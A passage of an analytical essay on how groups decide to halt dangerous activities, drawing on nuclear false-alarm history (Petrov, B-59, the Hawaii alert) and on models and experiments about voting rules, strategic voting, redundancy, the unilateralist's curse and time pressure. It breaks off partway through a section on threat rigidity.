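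Blair, the former US launch officer, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig's account of the procedure is more detailed, but he acknowledges that the Soviet record is fragmentary, and we cannot tell from a written procedure what frightened leaders would have done. Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, notes there (2022) that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

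Russia's mission to the United Nations has said that neither Russia nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source of data. Maggelet (2019) quotes the statement in *Soviet Officer "Saves World" Bravo Sierra*, a polemic against the popular versions of the Petrov and B-59 stories. The mission had an interest in sounding reassuring, but the American response in 1979 is consistent with its claim.

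The 1995 incident may also have been less dangerous than its reputation suggests. Scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Russian nuclear forces went on full alert and President Yeltsin activated his command briefcase. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that someone demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

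Much of the safety Podvig describes came from the willingness to wait for explosions before retaliating. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. Podvig is not sure the actual procedure has changed. If it has, a false alarm would be more dangerous now than it was in 1983.

### What happened on B-59?

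Four Soviet submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October, American ships surrounded B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the Soviet commanders later said the message never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Peace News, a pacifist magazine, says B-59 received the message but that the crew could hardly tell practice charges from real ones.

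Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, describes in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* about four hours of explosions, temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting one after another in the foul air. Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach Moscow. He shouted that war might already have begun and ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or report what either officer advised.

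Later accounts disagree about whose consent Savitsky needed:

- Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010) describes a private agreement to fire only if all three officers were in favour, followed by a vote in which Arkhipov alone refused. Its author, Michael Krepon, warned that oral histories depend on the storytellers' memories and invited corrections.
- Peace News treats the consent of all three as a requirement.
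- The National Interest's *Exposed* says that the approval of two officers was normally enough and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard.
- The National Security Archive reports that captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

Evidence from another submarine suggests a stricter rule. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes an incident on B-130, where the captain ordered torpedoes prepared to impress the political officer. The security officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain later told his subordinates that he had never intended to use the nuclear torpedo.

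Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident concerns what happened after B-59 surfaced. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that a low-flying US aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with powerful searchlights and fired its cannon. The written instructions allowed the captain to use conventional weapons if he came under armed attack, so much depended on how he interpreted the gunfire. He might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and nobody would then have stopped to ask whether the plane was shooting at them. But once he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov, who was defending the navy's reputation and resented the press for publicising the story, did not mention a nuclear torpedo on B-59 or any part he had played in restraining the captain.

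The National Security Archive (2022) gives a fuller version from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. In his account, Savitsky believed that war had started and gave orders to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

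Peace News summarises another version from the historian Serhii Plokhy, who drew on the recollections of B-59's navigator and the officer in charge of its torpedo launchers. In that version, Savitsky did get down to the control room and ordered the torpedo prepared. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer flashing an apology and shouted down to stop. Neither Ketov nor the two officers witnessed the exchange on the tower, so their accounts of it are second-hand.

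Historians and participants also disagree about how close B-59 came to firing. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order to fire. Orlov himself thought an accident was a greater danger than an unauthorised launch. Maggelet points out that preparing the torpedo took at least three people and that loading it would have taken more time. However, *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005), which draws partly on eyewitness interviews, concludes that conditions might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Blanton's 2002 remark to reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, helped to establish the popular version.

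The testimony makes it likely that Savitsky at least began to order the torpedo's preparation and that Arkhipov helped to calm him, but it gives little support to the claim that they held a formal vote. The B-59 incident is therefore weak evidence about unanimity rules, though it is better evidence that having another senior officer present helps, especially one who could see what the Americans were doing.

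### Why the Hawaii correction took 38 minutes

In the other five incidents, people could avoid disaster by not firing. The Hawaii alert required an actual decision to halt something, because the false message would stand until someone withdrew it.

On the morning of 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer believed the threat was real, selected the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm it. The software did not require a second person's approval. At 8:07, phones across the state received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

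Colleagues learned what had happened when the alert reached their own phones, and the governor knew by 8:09 that it was false. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped the system from sending it again but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency had no plan for correcting a false alert and no message prepared. Staff made telephone calls, posted a denial on social media at 8:20 and asked FEMA what kind of alert they could use for a correction. They then wrote the correction and sent it at 8:45.

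The agency needed about two minutes to recognise the error and another 36 to tell everyone. A missile from North Korea would have arrived in about twenty minutes. The false alert went out quickly because the agency had prepared the message and given one person the power to send it, but it had done neither for a correction. Afterwards it prepared a correction that staff could send quickly, and it required two people to approve an alert. Requiring two people makes a false alert less likely but could delay a real one.

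### Why surviving near misses do not give a reliability rate

Some of these escapes depended more on one person's judgement than others did. On B-59, Arkhipov's judgement probably mattered a great deal. Petrov's was sound, but his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion without him. In 1979 and 1980, the safeguards worked largely as designed, with officials conferring and checking for other signs of attack. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, cite an earlier Chatham House study that found that human judgement had frequently averted nuclear incidents. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about which incidents were near misses.

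People often doubted a warning because it did not fit their expectations. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as dozens of Soviet missiles, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made an attack hard to believe. Petrov expected a real attack to be large. Such assumptions help when the warning is false, but they could also lead someone to dismiss a real attack that was small or unexpected. Every warning in this record was false, so everyone who doubted one was right. We therefore cannot tell from the record how often the same people would have missed a real attack.

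The absence of a mistaken launch also does not give a useful failure rate. Even if the six incidents were a random sample of independent, comparable trials, six incidents without a failure would be statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, since a group with that rate would still avoid failure in all six about 5% of the time. A longer list would narrow the range, but nobody knows how many serious false alarms there have been, particularly in the Soviet Union.

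Survivorship bias also makes it harder to infer how dangerous the false alarms were from the fact that none caused a nuclear war. Suppose there were twenty serious false alarms, each with the same chance of causing a war. The world would get through all twenty 82% of the time if that chance was 1%, but only 12% of the time if it was 10%. The absence of a war would therefore seem to favour the lower risk by almost seven to one. But if a war would have left nobody to count the false alarms, anyone able to count them would find that no war had happened, whichever risk was the true one.

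A nuclear war would probably have left some people alive to study it, so the record may still be weak evidence. If a war left a tenth as many people able to study the record, and we reason as if we were a random one of them, the odds in favour of the lower risk would fall from almost seven to one to less than two to one. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way about one's own survival. The Union of Concerned Scientists takes the absence of a mistaken launch to suggest that the chance of one is small but above zero. That inference is reasonable for a single alarm, but the clean record supports it less than it first appears to.

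Evidence is less biased when people would have survived either outcome. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Survivorship does not distort this error rate of about 3%, because historians could have recorded the incident even if every centre had obeyed. But this was a single order, and officers who readily disregarded a false order might also have disregarded a real one.

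## How does the voting rule change the risk of error and delay?

Although the record of false alarms doesn't show how often groups fail, we can calculate how a decision rule affects a group's errors and speed if we assume how accurate and quick each member is. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, above all on whether members make their mistakes independently.

### Errors and delay in a group of five

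Suppose five people each judge independently whether an activity is dangerous, and each is right nine times in ten. If any one of them can halt it, the group misses a real danger only when all five are wrong, which has a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵). When the activity is safe, the group carries on only if all five are right, which has a 59% chance (0.9⁵), so 41% of safe cases end in a false halt. If all five must agree to halt, the error rates swap, and the group fails to halt in 41% of dangerous cases and halts in 0.001% of safe ones.

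For the rules in between, let *q* be the chance that a member votes to halt, and suppose a halt needs *k* votes out of *n*. The chance of a halt is then

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = *k*, *k* + 1, …, *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. In real danger *q* is 0.9, so a rule of three out of five gives 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 99.1%. In safe conditions *q* is 0.1, and the same formula gives 0.9%. A majority therefore makes each error about 0.9% of the time.

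The rule also determines how long the group waits. Suppose five members respond independently, each after 10 minutes on average, and their response times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that someone answers in the next minute doesn't depend on how long they have already taken. The first vote then takes 10/5 = 2 minutes on average. The next takes another 10/4 = 2.5 minutes, with four people left, and the one after that another 10/3. The third vote therefore arrives after 7.8 minutes on average and the fifth after 22.8, of which 10 minutes are spent waiting for the last member. All five answer within 10 minutes only about 10% of the time.

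| Votes needed to halt | Missed halts, no deadline | False halts, no deadline | Average wait for that many votes | Missed halts, ten-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 41% | 2.0 minutes | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 4.5 minutes | 11% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 7.8 minutes | 37% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 12.8 minutes | 71% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 22.8 minutes | 94% |

The last column accounts for both misjudgement and lateness. A member helps to stop a real danger only by recognising it and answering within ten minutes. The chance of doing both is 0.9 × 0.63, or 57%. The majority rule did very well without a deadline, but with one it misses more than a third of real dangers, almost always because the votes come too late.

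If the activity stopped unless three members voted within ten minutes to continue, late voting would make a halt more likely instead of less likely. The group would miss only 0.2% of real dangers, but it would halt in 37% of safe cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, the theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. It makes two assumptions:

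- Each member has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- Whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are.

Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that chance approaches 100% as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

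A majority vote improves halt decisions only if members are right more than half the time when there is danger, as well as on average. Five complacent operators, judging independently, might each get 99% of safe cases right but recognise only 40% of real dangers. If most cases are safe, their overall accuracy is high. Yet a majority of the five would miss 68% of real dangers, compared with 60% for one operator alone, and adding more such operators would make the majority worse still. Letting any one of them halt the activity would be much better for this group, because it would reduce missed halts to 8% while causing false halts in 5% of safe cases.

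### When one error misleads everyone

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because members may have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot and noisy room.

Suppose the five original members all rely on one sensor, and in 5% of real dangers it reads normal, so they all vote to carry on. In the other 95% they judge independently and are right nine times in ten, as before. A majority of five now misses 5.8% of real dangers. A majority of nine misses 5.1%, and adding more members who rely on the same sensor can't bring the rate below 5%. If any one member can halt, the rate of missed halts still rises from 0.001% to just over 5%, because nobody sees the danger when the sensor fails.

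Separate evidence helps more than additional people. If two members had separate sensors that failed independently, and either member could order a halt, they would miss 2.1% of real dangers. A hundred members sharing one sensor would miss 5% under the same rule and would halt in almost every safe case.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem than Condorcet's, showing that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar result that assumes only that members face situations they judge well at least as often as misleading ones. In a misleading situation, a bigger majority is more certain to be wrong.

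With a common-cause error, a unanimous vote can even be less reassuring than a divided one. Suppose the chance of danger is 10% before the five members with the shared sensor vote. If all five vote to carry on, a chance of about 0.9% remains, mostly because the sensor may have failed. If four vote to carry on and one votes to halt, the chance is only about 0.01%. In this model everyone votes to carry on when the sensor misses a danger, so a single vote to halt rules out that failure. The working paper *When Consensus Acquits* applies similar reasoning to courts whose judges may have been captured, meaning that an outside influence controls their verdict. Honest and captured courts are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous. The paper gives the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example of an institution that acquitted a defendant when the judges unanimously found him guilty.

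### What if members vote strategically?

The analysis so far assumes that each member votes for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) show in *Convicting the Innocent* that well-meaning jurors may have reason to vote otherwise. Unanimous verdicts are usually defended as a way to protect innocent defendants, even though they let more guilty ones go free. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* connects this defense with Blackstone's maxim that convicting the innocent is the worse error, a view that makes it natural to require more votes to convict.

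A juror may privately think the defendant is innocent but have to vote without knowing how the other eleven will vote. Under unanimity, this juror's vote changes the verdict only if all eleven others vote to convict. If the others vote according to the evidence they saw, eleven people have found evidence of guilt and the juror is probably mistaken, so the juror has reason to vote to convict. But if everyone reasons this way, votes to convict no longer show that anyone found evidence of guilt. In the model's equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote to convict just often enough that neither vote is clearly better for them.

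A group can require unanimity either to stop or to carry on, and strategic voting has opposite effects in the two cases. When all members must agree to stop, a halt is like a jury's conviction, and a false halt is like convicting an innocent person. If danger and safety are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, then in equilibrium each of the original five members votes to halt about half the time when they see no danger. Compared with everyone voting according to what they see, this raises false halts from 0.001% to 5% and lowers missed halts from 41% to 23%. Both rates are well above the 0.9% under majority rule. Adding members doesn't solve the problem, since false halts approach 8% and missed halts 24%.

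When any one member can stop the activity, continuing requires unanimity, so the figures for missed and false halts swap. A member who sees danger may keep quiet, reasoning that their vote matters only if the four others all saw nothing. This strategic voting raises the rate of missed halts from 0.001% to 5% and lowers the rate of false halts from 41% to 23%.

This kind of reasoning lowers the average of the two error rates from about 20% to about 14% in both cases, because members are partly correcting for an extreme rule. But it depends on treating the others' votes as evidence. In a control room, an operator who notices that nobody has pressed the stop button can't tell whether colleagues judged the situation safe or never looked, so their inaction is much weaker evidence than a vote to carry on.

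*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three and six. Each participant received private evidence about which of two possibilities was true, then the group voted under either majority or unanimity rule, sometimes after a preliminary poll. As the theory predicts, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both findings with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes.

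A fairly small departure from the theory can reverse its prediction. In the five-member example, if members who see no danger vote to halt 30% of the time instead of the equilibrium 50%, unanimity produces false halts in 0.7% of safe cases, slightly fewer than under majority rule. It also misses 30% of real dangers. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later set of experiments with larger juries, found that people do vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts.

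Strategic voting doesn't seem to depend on participants being told the exact odds. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, still found it when they gave participants no explicit probabilities. These findings don't make unanimity a good rule for stopping something dangerous, because in the laboratory it protected against false convictions, which correspond to false halts.

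Before voting, members could avoid some of this guesswork by telling each other what they have seen. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought," although people often defend the rule on the grounds that it forces a group to talk. Discussion also takes some of the available time and can spread one member's mistake to the whole group.

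### When extra safeguards reduce safety

Adding people can also change how the existing members behave. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this might make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. A common-cause error, which Sagan calls a common-mode error, can defeat several safeguards at once. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

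Majority rule leaves much less room for people to rely on one another than a rule that lets any one person halt. Suppose one person watching alone would recognise 90% of real dangers. If five people watch and any one can halt, the group does worse than the lone watcher only if relying on one another lowers each person's detection rate below 37%. Under majority rule, the group does worse once that rate falls below about 75%.

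Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is at a real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds that security changes could hurt morale by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards suggesting that this had happened at some US nuclear plants after the regulator tightened security. He concludes that such arguments show only that planners should think carefully about the number of guards. They don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, which Bunn says Sagan acknowledges.

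The same caution applies to the two-person rule and any other requirement for extra approval. An extra approver helps most when they have separate evidence and know that their colleagues will not do the checking.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is that an initiative is too likely to go ahead when any one person can launch it. If *V* is the initiative's true value and *F* is the cumulative distribution of people's independent errors in estimating it, Bostrom and colleagues give the chance that at least one of *N* people thinks it worthwhile as 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. When *V* is negative, this chance rises towards 100% as *N* grows. They describe the result as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, because a group's average estimate tends to improve with size while its highest estimate moves further above the truth.

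Bostrom and colleagues use the United Nations Security Council as an example of the reverse case, in which any one member can block an initiative. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

One of the remedies they propose is for each member to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In their example, where members' estimates of an action's value have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimate of 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. Each member asks what would be true if everyone else disagreed, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do. Members don't need to communicate, but they need to know roughly how many others are in the same position and how those others will behave.

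Another remedy is to let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest member may act, which removes the bias but doesn't protect the group from that person's mistakes. A more realistic version is to name a duty officer in advance. With the response times assumed above, though, a duty officer would take an average of 10 minutes to respond, while the third of five votes would arrive after an average of 7.8 minutes.

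In their five-person simulations, a majority vote came close to the best achievable result. They acknowledge that it matters who gets a vote, because people who thought a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, and a vote among those who have the means will then lean towards the project. A vote among the operators of a dangerous activity could likewise lean towards continuing.

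Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already manage the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages can catch dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three. Where experience is scarce, people rely on different models and reach very different estimates, which makes the curse worse.

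The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have often done great good, citing Stanislav Petrov and Harriet Tubman among others. It argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already restrain people from acting alone, so a rule telling them to defer would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues had raised much the same objection, using Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an example. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that the curse could be real even if it has happened to offset an excess of caution.

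Petrov's role may not have been decisive, but the objection is still relevant to halts, because stopping other people's work takes the same willingness to stand out. The calculation that letting any one member call a halt causes false halts in 41% of safe cases assumes that everyone who thinks they see danger acts on it. If members are reluctant to act, the group will make fewer false halts but miss more necessary ones.

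### Choosing a rule by the cost of the errors

The threshold for halting derived earlier, expressed as odds of danger, is *F*/*M*, where *F* is the loss from a false halt and *M* the loss from a missed one. In the group of five, each vote to halt multiplies the odds of danger by nine, because a member is nine times as likely to do so in danger as in safety. Each vote to carry on divides the odds by nine.

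Suppose the chance of danger is 1% after an alarm and before anyone votes. If a missed halt does 100 times as much harm as a false one, three votes against two justify a halt but two against three do not, so majority rule is best. If a missed halt does 10,000 times as much harm, two votes to halt are enough. One vote against four justifies a halt only if a missed halt does more than about 72,000 times as much harm as a false one. Without a deadline, letting any one member halt is right only when a missed halt does vastly more harm than a false one or when members tend to overlook danger.

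A deadline changes this. The table gives the expected loss from one such alarm, in multiples of *F*, and includes the option of halting immediately without a vote.

| Votes needed to halt | *M* = 100*F*, no deadline | *M* = 100*F*, ten minutes | *M* = 10,000*F*, no deadline | *M* = 10,000*F*, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: halt at once | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
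| 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 8.1 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 41 | 94 |

At the lower stakes, a ten-minute deadline changes the best rule from three votes to two. At the higher stakes, it is best to halt at once without a vote, even though 99 in 100 of those halts will be unnecessary. These results assume that people's errors are independent. If everyone relies on the sensor that misses 5% of dangers, no voting rule can bring the expected loss at the higher stakes below 5*F*, which strengthens the case for halting at once.

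If a halt can be undone, the group can separate the urgent decision from the lasting one. Suppose any one of the five can pause the activity, and a majority then takes as long as it needs to decide whether to stop for good. With ten minutes to pause, the group misses 2.2% of real dangers, compared with 37% if a majority has to agree within ten minutes. It wrongly stops for good in only 0.8% of safe cases, but pauses needlessly in 28%. At the lower stakes, the expected loss is 0.03*F* plus the loss from those pauses. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* divides authority over training runs in much the same way.

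A pause has this advantage only if it is safe and causes little disruption, and an abrupt stop in a chemical plant may be neither safe nor easy to absorb. Bostrom and colleagues note that even reversible actions can waste resources and lead some members to repeatedly undo what others have done. A group can limit this by requiring new evidence before anyone calls a second pause. It needs more votes for steps it can't reverse. For example, a company could let one person pause an AI training run, since it can resume the run later, but require several people to approve deleting the only copy of a model.

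## What does time pressure do to a group's judgement?

In the calculations about voting rules, each member's opinion was settled before the vote. Most groups talk first, which can help a great deal when members have noticed different things. Suppose three engineers oversee a plant where the chance of serious danger is normally 1 in 1,000. Failing to stop a dangerous plant would be 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one, so they should stop it once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Each has noticed a different, unrelated oddity that multiplies the odds of danger by five. If they don't talk, each engineer knows of only one oddity, puts the chance at 0.5% and votes to carry on, so the plant keeps running even if a single vote could stop it. If they had told each other what they had seen, they would have put the chance at about 11% and stopped the plant.

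In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the information that everyone has points to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know separately.

### Do groups pool what they know?

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes the experiment that began this line of research. Students met in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the four members together had all eight. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with scattered information, only 18% did, even though the instructions had warned that other members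 might know different things.

In groups where the scattered facts made candidate B wrongly look best, discussion tended to reinforce the mistake. Support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. The first is that a fact everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact known to one has a 30% chance. The second is that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Seven groups with scattered information did choose A, and in each of them at least two members had preferred him from the start.

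Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the inferior option most of the time even though members had the same goals and financial incentives.

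A recent experiment comes closer to a decision under a unanimity rule. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates in an online chat, and paid a bonus only if all three members voted for the right one. Of the 46 groups without assistance, 15 (33%) succeeded. Each group held six private facts about the best candidate but mentioned fewer than two on average. A group failed if even one member voted for the wrong candidate, so the success rate reflects both poor judgement and failure to agree.

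Groups may share more information when they think the evidence can settle the question. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave students a murder mystery and told some groups that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others that they didn't. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, cites this work as showing that groups share more of their private information when they think a task is solvable. People deciding whether to halt something often can't assume the evidence will settle the question, because they may have to act before it is conclusive.

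### What happens when the group is in a hurry?

Bowman's own experiment tested time pressure on 118 groups of three students, who chose between two fictitious cholesterol drugs. Of 49 other volunteers who read all the facts, 82% preferred Drug B. Each group member read only a selection of facts that favoured Drug A, and 87% of members preferred A before the discussion.

All the groups could win a cash prize for choosing correctly. Bowman told half of them to take their time. The other half got a stopwatch and learned that only the fastest correct groups would enter the prize draw. Some groups had to rely on memory, some kept their fact sheets, and some had sheets on which Bowman had underlined the facts that only the member holding that sheet knew.

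| What members had during the discussion | Correct choices without time pressure | Correct choices under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 20% of 15 groups | 19% of 16 groups |
| Fact sheets | 45% of 29 groups | 23% of 30 groups |
| Fact sheets with private facts underlined | 71% of 14 groups | 43% of 14 groups |

Across all three conditions, 45% of the unhurried groups chose correctly, compared with 27% of the hurried ones. The overall difference was statistically significant, but each row had too few groups to show a clear effect on its own. The hurried groups talked for less than four minutes on average, and the unhurried groups for about twelve. Hurried groups with underlined facts did about as well as unhurried groups with ordinary fact sheets, which suggests that knowing who has which facts can partly compensate for having less time.

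The published version, *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), adds that groups normally favoured facts everyone knew, but groups with fact sheets favoured facts only some members knew. That reversal was weaker under time pressure.

Earlier experiments with the same two drugs gave conflicting results. *Group decision making* (Kelly and Karau, 1999) found that time pressure could improve or worsen a decision, depending on what members believed at the start. By Bowman's account, it helped when members leaned towards the right drug and hurt when they leaned slightly towards the wrong one. When they leaned strongly towards the wrong drug, it seemed to help, though the result fell short of statistical significance. Karau's doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, found nearly the reverse. Time pressure made decisions worse only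 when members started with a strong consensus for the wrong drug.

The disagreement matters for halts because a group that starts out wrongly sure that an alarm is false is in the same position as one that strongly prefers the wrong drug. Bowman's criticisms of the 1999 experiment make its surprising result less persuasive. The hurried groups reported feeling little time pressure, and having to imagine reporting to the company's president may have made them more careful. Bowman applied stronger pressure to groups with a strong wrong preference and found that it hurt, as Karau had. Hurrying probably makes it harder for a group to escape a mistaken first impression.

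Bowman's hurried groups had no deadline. They could keep talking, but doing so reduced their chance of winning a prize. The experiment therefore tests whether people cut a discussion short when speed is rewarded, not how they use the time when they have only four minutes.

Talking longer does not guarantee a better decision either. In Bowman's experiment, groups that talked longer were more often right, but Sharika and Platt's team found no clear difference. They gave groups of three to six people up to fifteen minutes to choose a candidate for a university post. Of the 44 groups they analysed, the 23 that chose correctly talked for about 9.3 minutes and the others for about 8.2, but the team concluded that it had too little data to say whether length mattered. Bowman also cites an experiment in which groups that sat during a meeting talked longer than groups that stood, but did not make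 better decisions.

### How deadlines narrow a discussion

Karau and Kelly (2004), in *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, explain such effects with their Attentional Focus Model. As time gets shorter, a group concentrates on whatever seems most important for finishing the task. Moderate pressure helps by cutting out distractions and small talk, but under severe pressure the group also drops relevant facts or stops doing the social work that keeps its members coordinated. Performance should therefore rise with pressure at first and then fall.

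Karau and Kelly found in 1992 that performance was best under moderate time pressure. Baumann notes in *Time Pressure, Performance, and Awareness of Group Members in Co-acting Groups* (1998) that they created the pressure by shortening the time allowed, which also made the task harder. Baumann instead gave everyone the same time and varied the number of anagrams they had to solve. People sat in threes but worked separately. Those with a moderate load did best, even after Baumann adjusted for difficulty and effort. As the load grew, people noticed less about their companions' appearance but estimated their scores about as accurately. Because nobody had to cooperate, the rise and fall in performance may come from individuals and have nothing to do with groups.

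The model is also hard to use for prediction, because its predictions depend on which facts a hurried group will find important. Kelly and Karau expected time pressure to hurt groups with a strong wrong preference, but it seemed to help them, while Bowman, using the same model, expected time pressure to help and found that it hurt.

In the studies Bowman reviews, hurried group members agreed sooner, deferred more to the leader, shared speaking time less equally and departed from standard decision procedures. In a control room, any of these could keep a junior operator's observation out of the discussion. But Bowman also cites mock juries that reached decisions in much the same way regardless of their time limit, and product development teams whose work did not suffer under time pressure. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a literature review, concludes that time pressure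 generally impairs performance because it limits people's capacity to think.

The effect also varies from team to team. Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015), in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, studied 111 project teams at work and found that performance did not rise or fall in proportion to the pressure the teams felt. In *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (2022), an experiment with 142 teams of four, time pressure harmed mixed teams more than single-sex ones, apparently because members of mixed teams withdrew more from the work. This is a problem for anyone who forms a varied group hoping for more independent judgements.

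*A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* compared groups of three with sets of three people who worked alone, at three levels of time pressure. The groups did worse than the best of the three individuals, whether or not they followed a structured procedure. The result shows that groups waste some of their members' ability, but a lone decision-maker wouldn't necessarily be more reliable, because nobody knows beforehand which individual will do best. An organisation that names one duty officer gets that person's judgement, which may be average or worse.

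### Threat rigidity and groupthink

Students choosing a drug under time pressure have little to fear, but threat may have effects of its own. In 1981, the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which holds that people and organisations under threat take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, then fall back on familiar, well-practised responses. This works well if the danger is familiar, but it can be disastrous if the danger is new.

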